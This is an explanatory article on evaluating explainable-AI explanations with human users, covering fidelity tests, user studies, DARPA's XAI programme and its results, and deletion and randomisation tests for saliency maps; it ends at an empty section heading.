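# Evaluating AI explanations with human users

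## What does it mean to evaluate an AI explanation?

Explainable AI (XAI) covers AI systems, and tools added to them, that give people reasons for a system's outputs or behaviour. The need comes mostly from machine learning. A deep neural network produces its output through a very large number of small calculations, and a list of them would not be a useful explanation. Researchers therefore build explanations in other forms, such as a coloured patch on an image, a chart of expected rewards or a paragraph of text. Evaluating an explanation means finding out whether it is good. Some researchers use a computer to check the explanation against the system. Others run user studies, which are experiments in which people work with an AI system while researchers measure their answers or actions.

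*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes a US defence research programme that defined explainable AI partly by whether users can tell how a system will behave in future. One of the programme's intended users is an intelligence analyst who searches many images with a classifier, a program that assigns a label to each image. Suppose the classifier raises an alert, "two trucks loading", and highlights the part of the image that most influenced the label. The analyst must decide whether to act on the alert. Such systems raise many false alarms, so acting on every alert is a poor policy, but ignoring them all is also a poor policy.

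There are four things one might ask about the coloured region:

- Is it true to the system? (Did those pixels really drive the label?) Researchers call this fidelity.
- Does the analyst like it? This is explanation satisfaction.
- Does the analyst understand the classifier better? This concerns the analyst's mental model, a person's own picture of how a system works and what it will do.
- Does the analyst make better decisions about alerts?

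Experiments have found cases at every step where the answer to one question is yes but the answer to the next is no.

### How the answers come apart

Researchers often test the fidelity of an image explanation by deletion. They remove the pixels that the explanation marks as most important and watch how fast the classifier's accuracy falls. A fast fall means that those pixels mattered. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, ran this test on classifiers that they had trained in different ways. On small pictures of clothing, the explanations' fidelity scores were nearly equal, at 0.22 for an ordinary classifier and 0.23 for one whose training smoothed its internal signals and hardened it against tampered inputs. But when 65 graduate students rated explanations from both classifiers, on clothing and on a second set of pictures, they gave the ordinary classifier's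 explanations 2.1 out of 5 for providing sufficient information and the other's 3.3. Students called the ordinary classifier's explanations "too noisy". The comparison is imperfect because each explanation came from a different classifier and the fidelity scores on the second set of pictures were a little further apart (0.20 and 0.24). Still, a user could easily dislike an explanation that is as faithful as the alternative.

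The reverse error is probably more dangerous. An edge detector traces sharp transitions in a picture without using any classifier, yet *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) showed that its output looks strikingly similar to that of some explanation methods. An analyst who sees two neatly outlined trucks may conclude that the classifier responded to trucks, when the same outlines would have appeared without a classifier. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that training classifiers to give more plausible explanations did not necessarily make them rely less on shortcuts, such as a background that happens to correlate with the label.

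Liking an explanation doesn't bring understanding either. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to pick the best age for imaginary Americans to claim their state pension, with a benefits calculator supplying the right answers. After each practice question, one group read a useful explanation (this person will live long, so claim late and collect larger monthly payments). Another read a placebic explanation, text that looks like an explanation but carries no useful information (claiming at 70 pays this person the most). A third group got no explanation. All three then took a test without help. The two groups that read explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent. On the test, the placebic group missed the best age by 3.05 years on average, no better than the 2.87 years of the group with no explanation. The group with useful explanations missed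 by 2.52 years. Their gain over no explanation was modest and statistically clear only in the bonus money people earned for accuracy, while the placebic text clearly failed on both measures.

People who understand a system better do not necessarily use it better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple pricing model. The model used either two factors or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. Every version made the same predictions, so only the presentation differed. People who saw the two-factor formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its prices no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-factor version, even though the model was more accurate than they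 were on ordinary apartments. The model badly overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and in three of the four experiments, people who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

The likely reason is information overload. When the researchers added a note pointing out the odd apartment, the difference essentially disappeared. So transparency itself may not have caused the harm, and a better display might have prevented it.

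More recent experiments measure appropriate reliance, which means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% when people got only the advice to 66.9% when they also got a breakdown of the advice and written explanations. It rose because people followed the advice more often and the advice was right 75% of the time, but they became no better at telling good advice from bad. An analyst who accepted more alerts could improve in the same way, even if they failed to catch any false ones.

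"Better" also needs a baseline. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested a classifier that identifies familiar concepts in an image and uses them to choose a label. In an unfamiliar task, on images the classifier got right, people were correct 74% of the time working alone, 85% when they saw only its label, and about 90% when they also saw the concepts. Most of that gain came from the label. Haag (2026) pooled 27 articles in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* and similarly found that people given explained advice did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people given unexplained advice.

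### The kinds of explanation

The coloured region in the analyst's alert is an example of *feature attribution*, which gives every input a score for its contribution to the output. In a loan decision the inputs might be income and debts. In an image they are pixels, and the scores painted over the picture make a *saliency map*. The simplest recipe starts from $f(x)$, the classifier's score for the label it chose, and computes

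$$\phi(x) = \nabla_x f(x),$$

the amount by which that score would change if each pixel of the image $x$ changed slightly. Pixels with large values show up brightly. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies, points to a basic limit of such maps: they show where the important pixels are and leave open what the classifier makes of them. A bright patch behind a truck could mean cargo, an open door or the colour of the ground.

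A *counterfactual* explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, it might tell the analyst that the label would have been "parked vehicles" if the tailgate had been closed.

*Similar examples* are cases that the system treats as being like the current one. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used photographs of meals, which a simulated AI sorted by whether their fat content passed a threshold. Beside each meal, people saw four others that the AI had classed as similar. These examples can expose a mistake quickly. Most people can see what went wrong when churros with chocolate appear next to sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

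A simpler *stand-in model* imitates the complicated system, and people read the stand-in instead. Gunning and Aha call this model induction. The stand-in for the truck classifier might be a short decision tree that raises the alert if there are two large vehicles with boxes between them. The tree is informative about the classifier only where the two agree, and one would expect them to disagree in unusual cases, where an analyst most needs help.

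Finally, there are *written reasons*, such as "the trucks are parked back to back with boxes between them", which now often come from a language model. People can read them easily but also tend to overrate them. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024) asked people how much insight these texts gave them into a classifier's decision, and noted that the answers reflect how well people think they understand and do not measure fidelity. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written reasons made people rely on the AI more, in large part when it was wrong, and hardly changed people's accuracy.

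Haag found no significant difference in task performance between attribution, counterfactual and similar-example explanations. This is weak evidence that they are equally good, because the comparison divided only 27 articles among them.

### Explaining a system that acts over time

The analyst's classifier takes in one image and outputs one label. Many AI systems instead take a long series of actions, and developers often train them by reinforcement learning (RL). *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes how RL works. The learner, called the *agent*, might be the software flying a drone. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state* (position, battery, wind), and chooses an *action* (turn left, climb). The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*, such as +10 for reaching the target and −1 for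 each minute of flight. Over many attempts, the agent learns a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state. The aim is to maximize total reward over time, so the policy may select an action that reduces reward now but increases it later.

That last point makes explanation harder. A saliency map can at least point at the reasons for a label, because they are in the image, but the reasons for an action lie largely in events that have not happened yet. Many RL agents summarise those events in a single number, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. For example, a drone might earn 10 points at once by flying over a ridge, or lose 5 points now and earn 15 later by flying around it. Without discounting, both routes have a value of 10, so an operator who sees only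 the values cannot tell them apart. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, identify this compression as a key obstacle and propose showing people the expected outcomes step by step.

It is also less clear what the explanation should cover. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a particular sequence of actions or the whole policy. An operator who wonders why the drone turned left needs an explanation of that action, while one deciding whether to send it on tomorrow's mission needs something closer to an explanation of the whole policy. The kinds of explanation described above are also used here, but unevenly. Saulières lists 34 works that build a stand-in for an agent's policy, half of them using decision trees, and notes that counterfactuals are still uncommon in this area. Testing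 is harder too, because a person can correctly predict the drone's next turn without knowing where it is heading.

### Three levels of evaluation

Not every system needs an explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) say that sorting mail by postal code doesn't need one, because people have studied the problem thoroughly and trust the results. They argue that explanations matter when nobody can fully specify what the system should do. The analyst is in that position because no one can list every kind of false alarm in advance. For such cases, they distinguish three levels of evaluation.

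*Application-grounded* evaluation, the most demanding level, has real users do real tasks. Working analysts would handle real alerts with and without explanations, and the researchers would count the errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations that humans write for one another, but few experiments include one. This level directly tests the system's intended use, but it is slow and expensive because experts' time is scarce, and a result about analysts and trucks may not hold for doctors and X-rays.

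*Human-grounded* evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, say what change to an input would alter the output, or predict the system's output. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports a typical experiment, in which people predicted an image classifier's output correctly 60.7% of the time with saliency maps and 55.1% without. Experiments like this are cheaper and can include far more people. They can show whether an explanation conveys anything at all, but they don't settle whether it would help an analyst at work.

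*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. A computer scores the explanation on some formal property, such as its fidelity under deletion or the number of factors it contains, so researchers can compare thousands of explanations overnight. A checklist of explanation goodness, which a specialist fills in before any user sees the explanation, takes almost as little effort. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend functionally-grounded evaluation mainly where earlier human experiments have shown that the property matters, or where a method is still immature.

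They hoped that the less demanding levels would come to predict results at the most demanding one. So far they mostly haven't. Müller reports that fidelity scores for saliency maps typically diverge from the results of user studies. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that different measures can also rank the same two explanations in opposite order. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people who had to predict the AI's answer preferred and trusted explanations that showed similar meals, while people who had to judge the fat content themselves preferred and trusted a list of ingredients. Yet the second group caught more of the AI's errors when shown similar meals. The researchers' explanation, which seems right, is that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the AI, whereas people making their own decision can skim.

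Even so, most of the field stays at the least demanding level of evaluation or does no evaluation that involves people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found 128 (0.7%) that reported a human study. The keyword search will have missed some, and some of the papers searched never set out to help lay users, but the search would have to have missed a great many for human studies to be common.

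### Whose questions?

"Real users" can mean end users, developers or auditors. The analyst is an *end user*, someone who relies on a system's output for a task and did not develop the system. If the saliency map highlights bare ground, a developer has found a fault and can retrain the classifier, while the analyst only has a reason to doubt this alert. An auditor, who checks the system on behalf of a regulator or the public, cares less about any single alert than about whether the classifier makes systematic errors.

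For a long time, end users were the neglected group. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) examined how organisations used explanations and found that most deployments served engineers who were debugging the model.

What makes an explanation good depends on its purpose. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 35 XAI experts and 32 people with investment experience to rate the importance of twelve properties for different uses. For auditing, fidelity came first at 4.66 out of 5, and completeness, or covering everything the system takes into account, got 4.28. For finding out what a system can do, as a new user would, completeness fell to 3.45 and ease of understanding tied for first. These ratings are opinions about imagined situations, and people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them.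 Still, the ratings are a reason to check who took part in a user study before applying its results. The students who found the saliency maps too noisy all had at least a year's experience in computer vision, which makes them closer to developers than to the analyst.

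## How did DARPA's programme test explanations?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US military. Between 2017 and 2021 it paid eleven teams to build AI systems that come with explanations and test whether the explanations helped people. It aimed the work at end users, such as the analyst with the truck alert or an operator who sends drones on missions.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), set the goal of enabling users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Because trust has to be appropriate, an explanation fails if it makes analysts trust every alert more, including false ones. Asking people how much they trust the system therefore can't show whether the explanation worked.

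DARPA also expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Deep neural networks were often the most accurate systems but the hardest to explain, while decision trees were easy to read but less accurate. A classifier that misses half the trucks is of little use to an analyst, even if it is easy to explain. So the tests had to measure both how well each system did its job and how much its explanations helped people.

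### Two challenge problem areas

DARPA chose two areas for its challenge problems, the tasks on which teams would build and test their systems. In *data analytics*, a system would classify events in a mixture of video, images and other data. In *autonomy*, a system would use reinforcement learning to learn a policy for a simulated vehicle such as a drone. Each area paired a major kind of machine learning with a military need: classification with intelligence analysis, and reinforcement learning with autonomous systems.

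The case for data analytics was that analysts already receive more recommendations from algorithms than they can follow up. They have to weed out false alarms and notice when a model drifts, meaning that its accuracy falls as new data becomes less like its training data. DARPA preferred problems in which the video alone would not make the explanation obvious. This seems wise, since someone who can already see two trucks being loaded gains little from even a good explanation.

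The autonomy case was based on test operators, who try out a new system and decide how and when to use it later. Real conditions often differ from those the designers expected, and people find uses that nobody planned. DARPA was more interested in explanations of high-level decisions, such as why a drone turned back, than in how the drone controlled its motors. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) described an operator who reads the explanation after a mission and then chooses which future tasks to delegate. A researcher can immediately mark the analyst's decision about an alert right or wrong. The operator's choice is harder to test because its quality depends on how later missions go.

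### The plan of 2016

The plan had two phases. In phase 1, lasting 18 months, each team would demonstrate its system on its own test problems. In phase 2, lasting 30 months, all teams would face common problems defined by a government evaluator. There would be one formal evaluation in phase 1 and two in phase 2, about a year apart. DARPA did not want every project to have its own tailored problem, and Gunning, the programme's manager, asked bidders to think of problems that could grow into an open international competition.

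Giving teams the same problems makes their results easier to compare. Suppose one team's explanations raise people's accuracy by ten percentage points on questions about photographs, and another's raise it by four points on drone missions. Nobody can tell from these results which team explains better. The comparison would be meaningful if both teams had used the same missions and similar participants.

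For the common problems, DARPA laid out a sequence of seven steps:

1. The evaluator gives the teams a subject area, training data or a simulator, and a description of tasks that might appear in the final user test. The problems change and get harder, so that teams can't tune a system to just one of them.
2. Each team trains a model. The evaluator may track the hours of human work involved, because DARPA did not want teams to rely on experts who build knowledge into the system by hand.
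3. The team connects the model to an explanation interface, the part of the system that the user sees.
4. A user works on a task while the system supplies decisions or actions and explains them.
5. The decisions and explanations help the user's performance or harm it.
6. The evaluator measures the model's accuracy and how far the explanations helped the user to understand and manage the system.
7. The evaluator puts existing machine-learning methods, with a basic interface, through the same problem as a baseline.

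Experiments with people take time, so DARPA planned three tiers of testing. Developers could run automated checks as often as they liked. Perhaps once a month, they could test explanations on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Once a year, a more intensive test would have people do more complex tasks with the system.

These tiers resemble the three levels that Doshi-Velez and Kim described a year later, but the top tier did not require real users doing their real jobs. Gunning told bidders to expect "surrogate users", people standing in for analysts and operators. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, many tests in DARPA's top tier would count as human-grounded.

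### Who did what

DARPA wanted each developer team to combine machine-learning researchers with specialists in human-computer interaction. Gunning expected eight to twelve teams, each costing about $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA chose eleven, which at those rates would cost roughly $9–22 million a year, though actual spending may have differed.

Three teams worked in both areas, three only on autonomy and five only on data analytics. The table gives the problems that Gunning and Aha list for phase 1 and the kind of explanation each team was building.

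| Team | Area | Test problems | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Both | Driving, the strategy game StarCraft II, questions about images | Reasons that come straight from the model, and reasons chosen with the user's beliefs in mind |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | Atari games, StarCraft II, pedestrian detection, activities in video | Narratives built from a causal model |
| UCLA | Both | Household robot in virtual reality, driving, networks of video cameras | Dialogue about a scene's parts, causes and the value of actions |
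| Oregon State | Autonomy | Custom strategy games, StarCraft II | Visual and written explanations for people who test agents |
| PARC | Autonomy | Simulated drone | Maps that split a flight into explainable segments |
| Carnegie Mellon | Autonomy | Standard RL tasks, power grid, service robots, educational software | Answers about why an agent chose an action |
| SRI International | Analytics | Questions about images and films | Written justifications with visual evidence |
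| Raytheon BBN | Analytics | Questions about images and video | Text, highlighted regions, similar cases, reasons against other answers |
| UT Dallas | Analytics | Activities in video and text, such as cooking | Readable probability models that users can correct |
| Texas A&M | Analytics | Social media, news, image sets | Heat maps and clusters of topics |
| Rutgers | Analytics | Images, text, questions about images, film events | Training examples chosen to teach the user |

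A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), worked on the psychology of explanation. Clancey names Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and himself as its core members in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. DARPA wanted the team to summarise psychological theories within a year and then build a computational model to predict how well a given explanation would work. In phase 2, the team was to compare the model's predictions with the developers' results every year. An accurate model would have let developers discard poor explanations before recruiting participants.

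The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. With IHMC's help, it wrote a framework for phase 1 that the developer teams used as a template for their own experiments. The call gave it a much larger role in phase 2, when it would supply the problems, test data and participants, obtain the ethics approvals and analyse the results.

### The model of explanation behind the tests

The IHMC team's main contribution to the tests was a model of what happens when someone receives an explanation. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents a version in which instruction gives the user an initial mental model of the task and the system, which explanations and experience then revise. An analyst might start out believing that the classifier looks for trucks. If an explanation shows that it reacts to boxes between vehicles, the analyst can predict that a car park next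 to a warehouse will trigger it.

A better mental model should lead to better decisions. It should also change trust. People often begin with trust or mistrust that has little to do with the system's actual performance, and experience should replace it with appropriate trust, which leads to appropriate use. In outline, the model is a chain:

$$\text{good, satisfying explanation} \rightarrow \text{better mental model} \rightarrow \text{better performance and appropriate trust}$$

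Hoffman and colleagues call this chain a hypothesis, and either arrow can fail, as the first did in the pension experiment and the second in the apartment experiment. The chain is therefore a poor predictor of what a satisfying explanation will achieve, but it is useful for deciding what to measure. If explanations don't improve the analyst's decisions, measurements along the chain can show whether the analyst never understood the classifier or understood it but didn't use that knowledge.

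Gunning and Aha list five measures that followed from the model: explanation goodness (judged against criteria fixed in advance), explanation satisfaction, the user's mental model (including predictions of what the system will do in new situations), task performance, and appropriate trust and reliance.

The teams also measured the accuracy of the AI model itself. The 2016 list had no separate measure of goodness, and it offered "extra credit" for *correctability*, meaning whether users could find and correct the system's errors. DARPA thought correcting errors was beyond most machine learning of the time.

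Neither list has a separate category for fidelity, which is a gap. The mental-model test partly covers fidelity, because someone who believes a false explanation of a classifier should mispredict its output, but only on inputs where the explanation implies a different output from the classifier's. For example, if the classifier responds to bare ground but the explanation points to trucks, a test in which every truck stands on bare ground won't reveal the problem.

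### Four experimental conditions

The evaluation framework called for four conditions:

- **Full explanation:** people use the team's system, which explains every recommendation, decision or action.
- **No explanation:** people use the same system with the explanations switched off.
- **Partial explanation:** the system leaves out some of the explanation, so that researchers can see which parts matter.
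- **Baseline:** people use a state-of-the-art system that has no explanations.

The baseline is there because of the trade-off that DARPA expected. A team might have to accept a less accurate model in order to explain it, and comparing full explanation with no explanation would hide that cost. Let $A$ be the share of alerts that analysts judge correctly in a condition. Then

$$A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{baseline}} = (A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}) + (A_{\text{none}} - A_{\text{baseline}}).$$

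The first bracket is the effect of the explanation, and the second is the effect of switching to the team's system. Suppose analysts are right 80% of the time with the baseline, 74% with the team's system alone and 82% when that system explains its alerts. The explanation raises accuracy by eight points, but the switch lowers it by six, so the net gain is two points. A researcher who left out the baseline would report the eight-point gain without the loss from switching, while one who compared only the full system with the baseline would report a two-point gain and miss how much the explanation helped.

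If analysts reach 81% with the system's saliency map but without its written reasons, those reasons add one percentage point, which may not justify the time it takes to read them.

The design lacks two useful comparisons. No condition has people working alone, so it can't show whether they would do just as well without any AI. There is also no placebic explanation, which would give people something to read but no useful information. People who get a full explanation receive information, but they also have more to read and may spend longer on each case, and any of these could change their answers. A partial explanation would separate these effects only if the part that remained happened to be useless.

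### What changed

The programme started in May 2017. That November, the progress update *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) listed candidates for the common problems: questions about images and films, activities in video, strategy games including StarCraft II, and driving and drone simulators. According to DARPA's web page for the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the teams presented pilot studies in May 2018. The first formal evaluations followed that autumn.

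By 2019 the plan was already becoming less strict. Phase 2 was "Comparative Evaluations" in the original schedule but "Government Evaluations" in Gunning and Aha's, and the developers and the evaluator would select the problems. The IHMC team's task had also changed from a computational model of explanation to a theoretical one.

Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, who had run or supported the programme, confirm both changes in their 2021 retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. They write that trying many approaches across a breadth of domains soon looked more valuable than keeping to common problems. They also write that the computational model proved "a bridge too far", and that the IHMC team produced descriptive models instead. Researchers can use these to decide what to measure, but not to predict how much a particular explanation will help.

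The studies had no common task, so the evaluator needed another way to hold them to a standard. The Naval Research Laboratory, where Eric Vorm led the evaluation team, developed an *explanation scoring system* that graded the design of each user study on eight elements: the task, the domain, the explanations, the interface, the users, the hypothesis, the data collection and the analysis. A study of drone explanations would presumably lose marks if its participants knew nothing about drones, or if the researchers had not said in advance what they expected to find.

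A high score means that a study's result deserves some confidence, which is different from the explanation being any good. A well-designed study can find that an explanation is useless. (The scoring system is also easy to confuse with the Self-Explaining Scorecard of Klein, Hoffman and Mueller (2021), in *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems*. That one rates how well a system supports users who are trying to work out an explanation for themselves.)

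### Was it right to drop the common problems?

There is a good case for the decision, because different methods suit different problems. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* describes how Rutgers and GE Healthcare used examples to explain a system that looks for collapsed lungs, and tested these explanations on radiologists. Carnegie Mellon built a tool that helps people find classifiers with a hidden backdoor, which an attacker has planted to make them mislabel images containing a certain pattern. Neither project would have fitted a contest in StarCraft II or a drone simulator.

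A ranking on one task might also have been misleading, since people's preferences in the meal experiments changed with the task. The system that won on one drone mission might not have won on another, let alone in an analyst's office. The teams differed in their models and interfaces as well as their explanations, so a ranking would have compared whole systems. Finding out why one system won would have required testing every team's system under the four conditions.

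Letting each team choose its own problem, participants and measures also had serious drawbacks. Nobody can compare the sizes of the effects across teams, and a team can pick a problem that happens to suit its explanations, perhaps without meaning to. The tests were also less independent than planned, because teams were largely testing their own products. The 2016 plan had the evaluator running the phase 2 tests, but the retrospective describes the programme's researchers designing and running the user studies, with the evaluator scoring the designs.

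A compromise seems to have been possible. Four of the teams in the table worked on questions about images, and three had StarCraft II among their problems. The programme could have shown the four image teams' explanations to the same participants, with the same images and questions. This would have given at least a small comparison and still left every team free to pursue its own domain. The teams would have needed time to adapt their systems to a shared set of questions, but this would have taken much less effort than the original plan.

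### What 12,700 participants showed

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. A researcher guided about 1,900 of them in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked through a study unsupervised, for example on Mechanical Turk. A local ethics board and then a Defense Department office reviewed every study protocol.

Each finding is based on only part of this total. Divided evenly, the total would give each developer team about 1,150 participants, roughly 170 of them supervised, and each team had to split its share between studies and conditions. Supervised participants had a researcher there to guide them through the experiment, but they were not necessarily experts.

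Turek, who took over as programme manager in 2019, summarised the results in a short list of lessons:

- Users prefer AI systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give decisions.
- Explanations improve performance only when the task is hard enough for the help to matter.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and they are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting an explanation can make people perform worse.
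- Measures can change over time.
- Letting users give the system advice raises their trust significantly more than explanations alone do.

These lessons deserve different amounts of confidence. The list gives no effect sizes and cites a report on the phase 1 evaluations, so some of it may rest on the first of the three rounds. The first lesson is believable, but it is little evidence that explanations help, because people also liked the placebic ones. The lesson about difficulty makes sense because someone who already gets nearly every case right has almost no room to improve. An explanation that made no difference on an easy task might therefore still help on a harder one. The lesson about effort is consistent with the apartment experiment, where participants probably had too much information to process.

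Of the six claims, the claim that explanations help more when the AI is wrong is the most important for an analyst and the least certain. It isn't true of explanations in general, because the apartment formula and the written reasons from language models both tended to have the opposite effect. Some of the teams' explanations may well have exposed errors, as churros next to sweet potato fries do. A reasonable reading is that an explanation helps with the AI's mistakes if it makes them visible, and that a fluent paragraph in favour of the wrong answer makes them harder to see.

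If measures change over time, a single session may also give misleading results. A one-off session on Mechanical Turk would not show whether an analyst who found an explanation helpful on the first day would find it tiresome after a month, or would learn to read a display that was confusing at first.

The programme also produced evidence against its starting assumption that explainability reduces accuracy. Gunning and colleagues report that explainability can sometimes improve a system's performance, and suggest that training a system to produce explanations gives it more to learn from. One of Turek's examples is a Berkeley technique that compares the evidence behind a classifier's decision with the evidence it had for that label in training, and can then revise the label. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.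 These gains are modest and were measured without users, but they show that explainability need not reduce accuracy. The retrospective adds that this may not hold in every case.

Gunning and colleagues call user studies the gold standard for measuring explanations and conclude that the best research teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction. They found no universal kind of explanation. A doctor, for example, would explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board, and they considered AI systems that adapt in this way to be well beyond what was possible in 2021. Although they had every reason to present the programme well, they wrote that after four years of work on the problem, developers still needed measures of explanation that were well established and easy to use.

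### The XAI Toolkit and later work

From the beginning, DARPA wanted the programme to leave behind software that others could use, which led to the Explainable AI Toolkit. Its website, XAITK, offers a common software framework and a searchable collection of the teams' separate contributions. Kitware, a software company that had worked on the Berkeley team, says it built the first version during a one-year project after the programme (Kitware, 2023).

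Developers still maintain part of the programme's work, but its scope is much narrower. *Xaitk-Saliency*, by Hu, Tunison and colleagues, presents a software package for making saliency maps. By 2024, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, the toolkit had become part of a Defense Department effort to supply software for testing AI models, with a focus on computer vision. Kitware had just won $2.2 million for another year of work on it and on a companion toolkit that tests how well vision models perform on changed images. DepScope's *xaitk-saliency*, a page that rates the package's health, lists an update in February 2026 and gives the package 20 out of 25 for maintenance but 0 out of 20 for popularity.

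So the software now mainly serves people who test AI models before others use them. Saliency maps are sensible for that purpose, but DARPA had set out to help analysts and operators, and software that draws the maps doesn't measure whether they help those users. The IHMC team's reports contain the material closest to DARPA's aim. XAITK's *Psychological Models of Explanatory Reasoning* collects these reports, including the literature review, rating scales for users and a guide to measuring mental models.

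Researchers are still trying to make studies of explanations comparable. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, where researchers and practitioners worked on experimental designs that others could reuse. This is less ambitious than the competition Gunning had in mind in 2016, because a shared design doesn't test rival explanations on the same task. But two teams that used the same design and reported better decisions would at least have measured them in the same way.

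## How can an explanation be checked before users see it?

Developers want to discard bad explanations before recruiting anyone for a user study. A computer can test an explanation's fidelity, an expert can go through a checklist, or a language model can grade it. So far, though, a good result on these checks seems only weakly linked to whether people do better with the explanation.

### Deletion tests

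Researchers turn a deletion test into a single number by tracking the classifier's output as they remove more and more of the image. Suppose the analyst's classifier gives the label "two trucks loading" a score of 0.90, and a saliency map ranks four equal regions of the image by importance. The test then goes as follows:

1. Cover the top-ranked region, usually with black pixels, and run the classifier again.
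2. Cover the next region as well, and continue until the whole image is black.
3. Plot the score against the share of the image covered, and compute the area under the curve.

A small area means that the score fell early, which counts in the map's favour. Here are invented results for two maps of the same image:

| Regions covered | Map A: ground, boxes, trucks, sky | Map B: trucks, boxes, ground, sky |
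|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If $s_k$ is the score with $k$ regions covered, the area is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{s_0}{2} + s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + \frac{s_4}{2}\right),$$

which gives 0.30 for map A and 0.50 for map B. Map B looks more sensible, but map A is more faithful. Covering the trucks hardly moved the score and covering the bare ground more than halved it, which should worry the analyst.

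Real deletion tests remove pixels in small batches and average the results over many images. Researchers often add an insertion test, which restores pixels instead. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) started from a blurred copy of each image and restored the most important pixels first, so a good map made the score rise early. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve to get a single number.

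The main weakness of these tests is that the altered images may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. If the classifier was trained on photographs, probably none of them had a black patch covering the ground. Its score might fall because the patch hides evidence or because the image is unusual, and researchers can't tell which from the test.

The choice of filler can therefore decide the result. Suppose we blur the regions instead of blacking them out, and the scores become 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.10, 0.10 for map A and 0.90, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 for map B. The areas are now 0.50 and 0.35, so map B wins, although the maps and the classifier are the same. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an experiment in which the ranking of six explanation methods changed with the filler. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that the usual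 ways of altering images are often poor at separating genuine explanation methods from randomly generated maps.

One remedy is to remove the same pixels from the training images and retrain the classifier, so that altered images resemble those it was trained on. But retraining takes a lot of compute, and the retrained classifier is not the one the analyst uses. A precaution that needs less compute is to repeat the test with a different filler, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does, and distrust any ranking that changes. Comparing each map with a random one also seems like a sensible minimum.

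A stable, high score on the insertion test shows that certain pixels can drive the network's output, but the network may reach that output through different internal calculations from those it used on the original image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised maps directly for the test, examined the network's internal calculations, and found that black images with no content could produce high confidence.

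Using several fidelity measures has limited value. *DocXEval* (2026) tested explanations of systems that read documents and found that five measures produced similar rankings, while two others didn't correlate with any of the rest. The agreement among the five is somewhat reassuring, but measures that all alter the input can share the same flaw.

### Randomisation tests

A randomisation test checks whether an explanation depends on what the classifier has learned. The researcher makes a saliency map of an image, replaces the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, and makes a new map of the same image. The two maps should look very different. If they are nearly the same, the original map can't have revealed much about the classifier. An edge detector fails this test completely because it uses only the image, not the classifier.

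Passing is weak evidence, though, because a program that generates a new random pattern every time would also pass. *Saliency Cards* (2022), a framework for documenting saliency methods, therefore lists a complementary kind of test that checks whether maps stay consistent between similar models, and the random program would fail it.

### Expert checklists

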